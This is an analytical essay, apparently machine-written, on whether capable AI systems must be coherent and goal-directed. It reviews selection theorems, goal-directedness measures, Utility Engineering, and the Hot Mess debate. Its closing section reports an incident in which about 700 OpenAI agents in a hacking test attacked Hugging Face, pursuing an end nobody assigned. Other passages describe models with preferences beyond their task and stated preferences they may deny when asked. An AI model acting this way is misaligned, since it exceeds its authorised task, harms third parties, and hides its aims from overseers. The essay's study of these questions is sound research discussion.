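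Shah thought coherence arguments could work with an added assumption, for example that there is some resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake.

The commenter DragonGod wrote an admiring review of Wentworth's post but had a more general reservation about coherence theorems. They assume that preferences are complete, never change, and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation, which isn't true of people. DragonGod also doubted that every important AI system would be an agent in the usual sense, giving the example of language models trained only to predict text. A theorem about agents might not apply to such systems, so DragonGod preferred to study whatever an optimisation process produces, whether or not it is an agent.

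### Features that help and features that success requires

Showing that a machine can succeed by maximising expected utility identifies one way to build a successful machine, but other machines may succeed without doing so. To support a claim that all successful agents have some feature, a theorem has to show that no agent can succeed without it.

DragonGod compared selection theorems to a result about sorting that does rule something out. Suppose a person has to put four numbered cards in order and can compare only two at a time. A method called merge sort, which orders two pairs and then combines them, never takes more than five comparisons. This shows that five are enough, but it doesn't rule out a method that never needs more than four.

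Four cards can start in any of 24 orders, and each order calls for a different rearrangement to sort them. Four comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish at most 16 cases (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). So every method that sorts the cards by comparing them in pairs, including methods that nobody has invented, will sometimes need a fifth comparison.

Even this proof covers only methods that compare cards. If the cards are numbered 1 to 4, a person can put each one straight into the right place without comparing it with any other. Similarly, a theorem about all agents that succeed at certain bets doesn't apply to a system that never has to make those bets.

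In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an earlier attempt at a proof of this kind, the Good Regulator Theorem, which was meant to show that anything that regulates a system must model it. But easy tasks don't require a model. If a greenhouse stands somewhere equally cold all year, a heater that never switches off can keep it at the right temperature without a model of the weather. To avoid this problem, a theorem has to assume that the agent succeeds at tasks so varied that no fixed behavior would work for all of them.

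### Betting on what an action will do

Aran Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several theorems with this aim. They assume that an agent has low regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible performance. If V is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task and V* is the highest chance that any agent could have, its regret is

δ = 1 − V/V*.

An agent that succeeds 76 per cent of the time at a task where the best possible rate is 80 per cent has a regret of 0.05.

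In each task, the agent predicts the results of its own actions. For example, a robot might face a door that sometimes sticks. It must first commit to a prediction about whether the door will open on more than *k* of its next *n* pushes. The robot then makes the *n* pushes, returning to the closed door each time, and succeeds if its prediction was right.

Suppose "more than *k*" has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If the robot makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its chance of success is 0.75 − 0.5*w*. Its regret is therefore 0.5*w*/0.75, or two thirds of *w*, so a regret of 0.05 means it bets wrongly 7.5 per cent of the time.

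The same reasoning works for other odds. Let the margin be the difference between the better bet's chance of success and one half. On any bet with a margin of at least γ,

w ≤ δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

The next table applies this to an agent with a regret of 0.05.

| Chance that the better bet succeeds | Margin γ | c(γ) | Highest possible chance of betting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.04 | No limit |
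| 60% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 5.3% |

The top row has no limit because the two bets are almost equally good. Even an agent that always chose the worse one would have a regret below 0.04.

If 0.05 is instead an average over many bets, the agent may have made all its mistakes on the clear ones. If only half the bets have a margin of 0.25 or more, it could choose wrongly on 15 per cent of those.

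### Working out a model from the bets

An observer can learn what an agent has to know about the door by asking for its bet at every value of *k*. Suppose the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes and the robot will make ten. A perfect bettor chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to 6 and "at most *k*" from 7 upwards. Nayebi estimates the probability that the door opens by counting the bets on "more than *k*", subtracting a half, and dividing by the number of pushes. This gives 6.5/10, or 0.65, for ten pushes and 0.695 for a hundred.

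With a single push the estimate is 0.5, and it would be the same if the door opened 90 per cent of the time. The robot needs to know only that the door is more likely to open than not. So an agent can succeed at one-step tasks without an accurate model, and the theorem becomes informative only as the tasks get longer.

Theorem 1 extends this from one door to a whole environment. It assumes that the agent can see the state it is in, that the rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. If its average regret is low over the bets for every state, action and possible next state, an observer can use its bets to draw up an approximately correct table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The average error in the table is at most

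t/√n + δ/c(γ), with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Here δ is the average regret, and γ can be any number between 0 and 1/2. For γ = 0.25, a regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the two terms are about 0.017 and 0.075. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, which depends on how well the agent bets.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) had already shown that an observer can recover a model from a competent agent. According to Nayebi, its theorem requires the agent to be competent even on its worst goal and to observe its world fully. An agent that made 999 bets perfectly but was certain to lose a thousandth bet that it could have won would fail that standard, even though its average regret would be only 0.001. Nayebi's version uses average regret instead, so it applies to more realistic agents, including those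 that choose partly at random. But it limits only the average error, so an observer can't tell which entries in the table to trust.

An agent can also have low average regret without knowing where any of its actions lead. In a world with 100 states, where each action always leads from a given state to the same next state, an agent could always bet on "at most *k*" and then wander at random until it has made its attempts. For 99 of the 100 possible next states, the transition never happens and the bet is right. For the remaining one, it happens every time, and the bet is wrong unless *k* equals *n*. The agent's average regret is therefore just under 0.01.

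The theorem still holds for this agent, because the observer's table would contain only zeros and be wrong about one entry in a hundred. But in such a world, regret must be far below 0.01 to show that the agent knows how to get from one state to another. In a world with a million states, it would have to be far below one in a million.

### What an agent has to remember

Most agents can't see everything that matters. Nayebi proves that such agents need memory, assuming that the tests include enough cases where each answer is clearly right. This assumption excludes agents that always give the same answer.

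Suppose a robot passes a red or a green light and enters a corridor that looks the same either way. The door at the end is open 75 per cent of the time after a red light and 25 per cent of the time after a green one. If the robot has forgotten the light, it has to bet on the door the same way in both cases. However it bets, its chances of being wrong after red and after green add up to 1, so its average regret is one third. A robot that remembers the light can have a regret of zero.

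These bets don't show exactly how likely the robot thinks the door is to be open, since it should bet on an open door whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. An observer can find out by letting it choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with known odds. If the robot prefers the door to a lottery that wins 70 per cent of the time but not to one that wins 80 per cent, it is treating the chance as between 70 and 80 per cent.

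Another result in the paper comes closer to something like a motive. If the conditions behind the tests sometimes change, a successful agent needs a lasting internal variable that tracks them. For example, a grey sky may make rain likely in the wet season and unlikely in the dry season, so the agent has to remember which season it is. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which influence many kinds of behaviour at once, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. In the weather example, the variable changes what the agent expects without making it want rain.

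### Goals that come from outside

These theorems don't require an agent to track differences that no task tests. If every bet is about doors, a successful agent may know nothing about lights except what helps it predict doors. Even a perfect table of what each action tends to do doesn't in general show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

The theorems also don't show that an agent contains a separate part that makes predictions. An agent could look up the best bet for every test in a giant table, just as Shah's program looks up its moves in noughts and crosses. An observer could work out the probabilities from the agent's answers, so the table contains that information. Nayebi's definition of a predictive world model seems broad enough to include such a table, since it covers any internal mechanism sufficient to determine the probabilities.

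More important for the dispute about goals, every task in the paper comes with its goal already specified. The agent's policy takes the goal and the history as inputs, and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving whatever goal it receives. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the agent acts consistently to bring about certain outcomes once somebody has given it a goal. It proves that such an agent must know how its world works, but does not show what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal.

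In Grace's terms, the theorem therefore doesn't show that successful agents have even weak goals of their own. Shah's twitching robot isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the robot doesn't attempt the tasks.

### What people will pay for

Shah always accepted that people might build machines to pursue goals that people supply. In an online debate about whether capable AI systems will be coherent, one commenter described an easy way to do this. Someone could ask a superintelligent machine that only answers questions what it would do if it had a certain goal and certain tools, then carry out its answers. The machine, which has no goals, would then be part of a system that pursues one. The commenter thought companies were already doing roughly this by training language models to act and building software around them.

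Another commenter argued that the tasks people want done require coherence, whatever kind of mind does them. A complicated task can take many actions, in several fields and over a long time, and all of them have to serve the same end. AI companies compete to build models that can complete longer tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On this view, they are already trying to build systems that stay coherent for longer.

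Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and a single step towards some other end ruins it. A system that strays on one step in a hundred will finish about one task in 23,000. To have an even chance of finishing, it must stray on no more than about one step in 1,400. If people keep only systems that usually finish such tasks, the ones they keep will rarely stray.

Real tasks are often more forgiving, because a worker can notice a mistake and correct it. But even then, a system that kept changing its goal would finish very few long tasks. Like Nayebi's theorem, this argument is about success at certain tasks, so it applies only where people want those tasks done. Someone who wants a program to translate one sentence at a time doesn't need this kind of consistency.

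### Coherent work by an incoherent worker

The writer who began the debate accepted that any process capable of achieving an end stays coherent while it does so, but denied that this makes the mind inside the process coherent. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose the model still strays on one step in 100, but a checking program catches and reverses 99 of every 100 lapses. The whole system now strays on one step in 10,000 and finishes about 90 per cent of its tasks, although the model itself is no more reliable than before.

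Organisations similarly get consistent work from people who are not consistent themselves. An accounts department can keep accurate books for decades while its clerks get bored, make mistakes and leave for other jobs. Gode and Sunder's auctions were efficient even though the traders bid at random. So when people pay for long tasks, they create pressure for a coherent process, but this puts pressure on the model to be coherent only if improving the model is a good way to improve the process.

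Training a model further so that its work no longer needs checking will often be worth the cost. Suppose checking costs $1 a step, or $1,000 a task, and the training costs $1 million. The training pays for itself after 1,000 tasks. A commenter observed that people want systems that need less supervision, and so will work towards AI that follows goals consistently, at least for a while. But if a cheaper program can do the checking, or the tasks rarely need it, developers could leave the model as it was.

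The debate's first writer also gave reasons to expect a gap between capability and coherence in the mind itself. People become more capable by earning money, taking courses and making powerful friends. They become more coherent in other ways, such as taking long walks to think about what they have really wanted over the years. Some people spend a lifetime on this and accomplish little else. Children and language models also acquire many tangled habits before they can examine any of them. The writer didn't consider this argument decisive.

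The dispute was partly about what "coherent" means. The sceptical writer took a coherent mind to be one that has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. One reply was that coherence only means avoiding dominated strategies, and that a person's wants can be varied and complicated. By that standard, many successful people are coherent most of the time.

A later discussion distinguished how efficiently a system uses its parts from how much combined work it can put into one task. Suppose a firm of ten people gets 90 per cent of the work it could from its staff, while a firm of a thousand gets 60 per cent. The small firm is better organised for its size, but the large one can put the work of 600 people into a project, compared with the small firm's nine. Long tasks require the large firm's ability to combine many actions, but they don't require removing every inefficiency,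 so a very capable system could succeed despite a good deal of internal conflict.

This may help explain why more capable agents are not necessarily more coherent on every measure. The evidence so far is mixed, though *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* finds that coherence stayed level or rose as models got larger in most of one study's experiments.

### From one task to a whole mind

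A defender of coherent minds pointed out that people can be extremely coherent when they play chess or spend twenty minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Learned habits can therefore let people pursue an aim consistently, and the same structure might come to control a mind's behaviour in general. The sceptic agreed that it might, but asked why anyone should expect this from training that isn't designed to produce it.

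The defender answered that conflicting parts of a mind all lose by fighting, so they have reason to cooperate. He had been browsing Twitter in bed at midnight, although earlier in the evening he thought this was stupid. He solved the problem by leaving his phone outside the bedroom, which let the part of him that made plans defeat the part that acted on impulse.

Another participant argued from cases like this that long-term aims should prevail over time, because the parts of a mind that have them will make plans to control the rest, while impulses make no plans. The sceptic replied that this holds only if a mind's own parts are the main influence on how it develops. Training data and surroundings may matter more, and they may reward quick impulses or fail to reward long-term plans. This seems a serious objection for a language model whose developers decide what to train it on, because the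 model can't carry out a plan to control its impulses unless it has some way to affect its own later behaviour.

The participants also disagreed about what today's language models want. The sceptic thought the models try to carry out each instruction but don't want tasks in general, since they make no effort to get more of them. A researcher answered that experiments on two earlier models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had tested explanations such as instruction-following and confusion. He found that these could not explain some of the models' choices, which made sense only if the models also had preferences about what happened after the task.

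How much this matters depends partly on whether a model carries anything from one task to the next. Suppose a company starts a thousand copies of a model every morning, gives each a different task, and erases what they have learned at night. Each copy may pursue its task consistently all day, but its plans don't carry over to the next day. If the model kept learning from all its tasks, an aim it picked up during one could influence the others. The sceptic saw no real need to connect tasks in this way. The researcher expected companies to do something like it soon, because they were openly working on it.

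Even copies that forget everything had the same training. If that training rewarded finishing long tasks, all thousand may tend to persist when something gets in their way. But one will persist in repairing a database and another in booking a flight, because the company gave them those tasks.

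## Measuring partial goal-directedness in AI systems

Training might make a model persist in its tasks, but researchers would still need a way to measure how much it persists. Ngo objected to Grace's gradient because nobody had identified a quantity that agents could have more or less of. Several candidate measures exist, and researchers have applied some to language models. They measure different things, so a model can score high on one and low on another.

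### How well a goal predicts an agent's choices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is the amount by which knowing an agent's goal improves predictions of its actions, compared with random guessing.

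Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and moves one way or the other. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese still has to allow for mistakes. For a single choice, MacDermott and colleagues give each option a probability in proportion to e^(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β stands for the agent's competence. If β is 0 the predictions are random, and if β is very large the agent almost always picks the best option. The score uses whichever β fits the agent best:

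MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln P(action) − ln(1/n))].

Here P(action) is the probability the observer gave to the action the agent took, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the agent's choices, and E averages over what the agent actually does.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With the best-fitting β, the observer predicts this choice with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of the prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

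| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can negate the score when an agent does worse than chance.

The highest possible MEG score grows with the number of choices. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices perfectly scores 6.9, while a mouse that gets 80 per cent of a hundred choices right scores 19. So MEG is closer to a measure of the evidence that an agent has a goal than of the goal's strength, and it makes sense to compare agents only on the same task.

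The result also depends on what the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. This is another form of Shah's construction for the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. Conversely, an observer can miss a goal by not thinking to measure what the agent cares about.

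The score also depends on whether circumstances vary. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for goal-directedness toward cheese if the cheese is on the left only half the time, but 0.69 if it is always there.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they made the agent move at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score of an agent that always acted optimally also fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. These agents were policies the researchers computed for one grid, so the results suggest that the measure works as intended in simple cases but don't show how goal-directed real AI systems are.

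Pooling a group's moves before scoring them can understate how goal-directed its members are. Suppose half the mice in a group always go to the cheese and half toss a coin to decide. Their average score is 0.35, but their pooled moves, which go to the cheese 75 per cent of the time, score 0.13. If half the mice always went to the cheese and half always avoided it, every mouse would score 0.69, but the pooled moves would score 0.

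### The probability that a system is an agent

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but plenty of behaviour is neither random nor aimed at anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared goals with simple reactions instead. They define a device as a system that one describes by its responses to what it meets, and an agent as a system that one describes by what it is trying to achieve. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

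P(agent) = G/(G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has one of the balloons as its goal and some chance of making a wrong move at each step. Each possible device moves according to what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved.

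When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was less than one in 200 million. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although someone might say it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was almost certainly an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also almost certainly an agent, because its route was hard to explain as a series of reactions.

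Another triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. Describing the triangle as a device explained this path better than describing it as an agent with one goal for the whole journey. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description became far more likely. A measure that assumes a fixed goal can therefore miss an agent that pursues several goals in turn.

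The triangle that moved at random for a hundred steps had an 8 per cent probability of being an agent. Both descriptions fitted it badly, but the calculation allows no third kind of system, so the 8 per cent doesn't measure how goal-directed the triangle was. MEG would give the same triangle a score close to zero.

The answer also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one system in a thousand were an agent, the probability that this system was one would still be just under 50 per cent after the direct trip to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the observer's background knowledge. They chose the movements to illustrate different cases, so the results can't show how common agents are, even in grids.

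### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

The experiments with both measures used small grids. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

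They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, while allowing for some randomness:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)).

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

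The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes in the largest models. Choosing at random within each pair would make 25 per cent of these groups circular, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

This alone is weak evidence of values, because a model that always chose the description that came first in the alphabet would have no circular preferences. Larger models may also contradict themselves less because they understand the questions better. Because a model has to choose, it has no way to say that it can't compare two outcomes, so the test can't properly detect the gaps that Thornley described.

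Two other tests gave results that an alphabetical rule would not produce. Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. This was true even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with a future election. They also wrote 20 short scenarios in which some situations were more likely than others to lead to a good outcome. Larger models tended to value situations by the outcomes they led to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

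One finding suggests the opposite. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that larger models' discounting was closer to hyperbolic. They emphasise that this gives considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting can also make preferences change with time. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $100 today to $150 in a month, since $150 divided by two is $75. It also prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, but after a year it will prefer to take the $100. A model could therefore rank its options consistently on any one day and still lack a plan that stays consistent over time.

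It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. This test still measured only what the models said, not how they acted. From GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A utility function fitted to only one of these kinds of question won't show such a conflict.

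Mazeika and colleagues studied 23 language models. The larger models had similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data, so the sample contains fewer than 23 independent cases. The study supports the claim that larger language models of that period stated more consistent preferences. It compared different models and did not track any one model over time, so it is not evidence that an incoherent model tends to make itself more coherent. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to choices about education and relies on the original study for the trend with size.

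### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model might rank outcomes consistently and still make little effort to bring any of them about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort. Their team included Shah. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

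GD = (actual result − random result)/(best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to stack two blocks as high as possible. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The researchers calculate from the model's skill at measuring blocks that it could reach 17 centimetres, but it builds a tower of 16.5. It gains 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A less skilled model that could reach only 16 centimetres, and does, scores 1 although its tower is shorter.

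Everitt and colleagues measured what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately. In the stacking task, blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement was typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block would be off by about 0.8 centimetres, but the average of sixteen measurements would be off by about 0.2. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would help.

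Models took many measurements when measuring a block was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when it was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and then built a poor pair of towers, even though its output included a remark that it should probably measure the blocks again. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer conversation did not explain the drop.

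The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs on each task. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Both scored very high because they did about as well as their individual skills allowed, even though neither could carry out a plan perfectly when the program sometimes replaced their moves with random ones or interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task, so it scored lower.

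Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Neither the encouragement nor the size of the task changed the model's ability, so ability alone can't explain its performance.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that goal-directedness of this kind is a stable trait of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before anyone treats the trait as well established.

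Two exclusions also limit the result. Everitt and colleagues left out runs that a model had not finished after about a hundred steps, which happened mostly with the smaller models. Models may have been least goal-directed in some of these runs, so leaving them out could make the smaller models look more goal-directed than they are. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The tests therefore cover eight models, most of them from 2024, and were run in March and April 2025. The results support the claim that a capable model may not use all its capabilities, which is enough to show that a model can be capable without being fully goal-directed.

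Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goals they were given. A model that stopped measuring early may have been following another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short. Its low score would then reflect a conflict between goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related worry that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so the paper examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

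### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that fails may be pursuing the wrong thing every time, or it may fail in a different way each time. To distinguish the two, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

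For programming tasks, a model scored 1 for each test its code passed and 0 for each it failed. Suppose a model passes a certain test 60 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore 60 per cent. If the model improves and passes 90 per cent of the time, its squared bias falls to 0.01 and its variance to 0.09, so error-incoherence rises to 90 per cent. For a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate as long as the model sometimes fails, so a model's measured incoherence can rise as the model becomes more reliable.

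Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of model from the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

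Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell on those questions as models grew, but bias fell faster.

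In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but a greater share of their remaining error was variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

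Some of this inconsistency is easy to remove by averaging several attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves bias unchanged. If the model that passes a test 60 per cent of the time averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, and its error-incoherence from 60 to 27 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and average over several attempts.

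### What the critics dispute

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They first called their measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM thought that readers would confuse this with incoherence in the ordinary sense. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would score as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but its total error is so small that the score hardly shows it can't pursue a goal. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency".

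Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defended the conclusion, saying that the measure is separate from how many errors a model makes and from how consistent its successes are. He would still prefer a model whose errors are mostly variance, because when it pursues something it wasn't trained to pursue, different copies are less likely to pursue the same thing. That seems right for two models that make equally many errors. If one makes far more errors than the other, we can't tell from their shares of variance which is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

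They also disagreed about how size affects incoherence. RobertM pointed to Google's Gemma 3 models, in which error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He said incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in the small networks and in a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models. RobertM rejected both examples. He argued that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. He also thought that the survey respondents' idea of coherence had nothing to do with how much harm an agent could cause.

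The finding about reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the cause may be the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one could support any of four. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers whichever model was used. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

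Hägele and colleagues also gave a general reason to expect inconsistency. Systems that optimise one fixed thing make up a vanishingly small share of all systems whose states change over time. RobertM's post responds with a passage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems able to produce grammatical English are just as rare. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. But we can't infer how often training produces a property from the share of possible systems that have it, just as we couldn't infer which reward functions designers would choose by counting the possible ones.

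The experiments measured the errors of a few model families on questions with known answers, and they support the claim that these models' errors vary more when their reasoning is longer. They don't show that the models become less goal-directed as they get larger, because a model that usually succeeds may pursue a goal steadily and still fail unpredictably.

### How the trends can all be right

*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models are more coherent, but *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that they are sometimes less coherent. The following invented figures show how one pair of models could fit both descriptions.

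| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three outcomes with circular preferences | 10% | 1% |
| Share of its abilities that it uses on a task | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of passing a programming test | 60% | 90% |
| Squared bias on the test | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Variance on the test | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence on the test | 60% | 90% |

The large model has more consistent preferences than the small model but makes no more effort. Its variance and bias are both lower, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias fell by more than variance.

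The studies also treat randomness differently. If a model prefers one outcome to another in 70 per cent of its answers, Mazeika and colleagues count that as a preference for the first when they test how accurately utilities predict its choices, so the other 30 per cent need not lower the model's score. Hägele and colleagues ask the same question many times to measure that kind of variation.

Findings would contradict each other only if they came from the same models, tasks and measure. Even then, the trend with model size might differ from the trend with task length. Suppose that doubling a model's size cuts error-incoherence from 50 to 40 per cent, but doubling the length of its tasks raises it by 20 percentage points. If people give the larger model tasks twice as long, error-incoherence will rise from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the larger model's errors would be less incoherent than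 the smaller model's on tasks of the same length.

### Seven hundred agents out of twelve hundred

Counts from real incidents can seem to show more directly how many agents pursue something. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58 per cent) joined in.

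If each agent had decided independently, 1,200 would be a large sample, and we could estimate the chance that such an agent would join to within about three percentage points. But the agents exchanged messages and had a task in common. Once some of them had started, others could read about it and help. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a group of *n* agents gives about as much information as

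n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 1,200 agents, with invented correlations.

| Correlation between agents | Equivalent number of independent agents | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 3 points |
| 0.01 | 92 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31 points |

Nobody can work out the correlation from a single incident, because that requires seeing how much the number of agents who join varies between runs. Perhaps 58 per cent would join every time, or perhaps the attack depended on one agent's suggestion and nobody would have joined without it. If an agent made that suggestion in half of all runs, and 58 per cent joined whenever it did, the average over all runs would be 29 per cent.

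Joining the attack is also a poor test of whether an agent has goals. An agent that kept to its assigned work may have pursued a goal more steadily than one that dropped it to help others. Some of the 500 that stayed out may not have seen the messages, or may have had nothing useful to add. Some of the 700 that joined may have done one small job because another agent asked. The group could therefore have pursued its target persistently even if many of its members did not.

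The count covers one company's agents in one test. It shows that hundreds of such agents can come to work towards an end that nobody assigned them, but it doesn't give a rate for AI agents in general, or even for the same agents working alone. To estimate the rate for agents working alone, researchers would have to run the test many times with agents that can't communicate. Repeating those runs with agents that can, and comparing the two rates, would show how much of the 58 per cent came from the messages and how much from the agents themselves.
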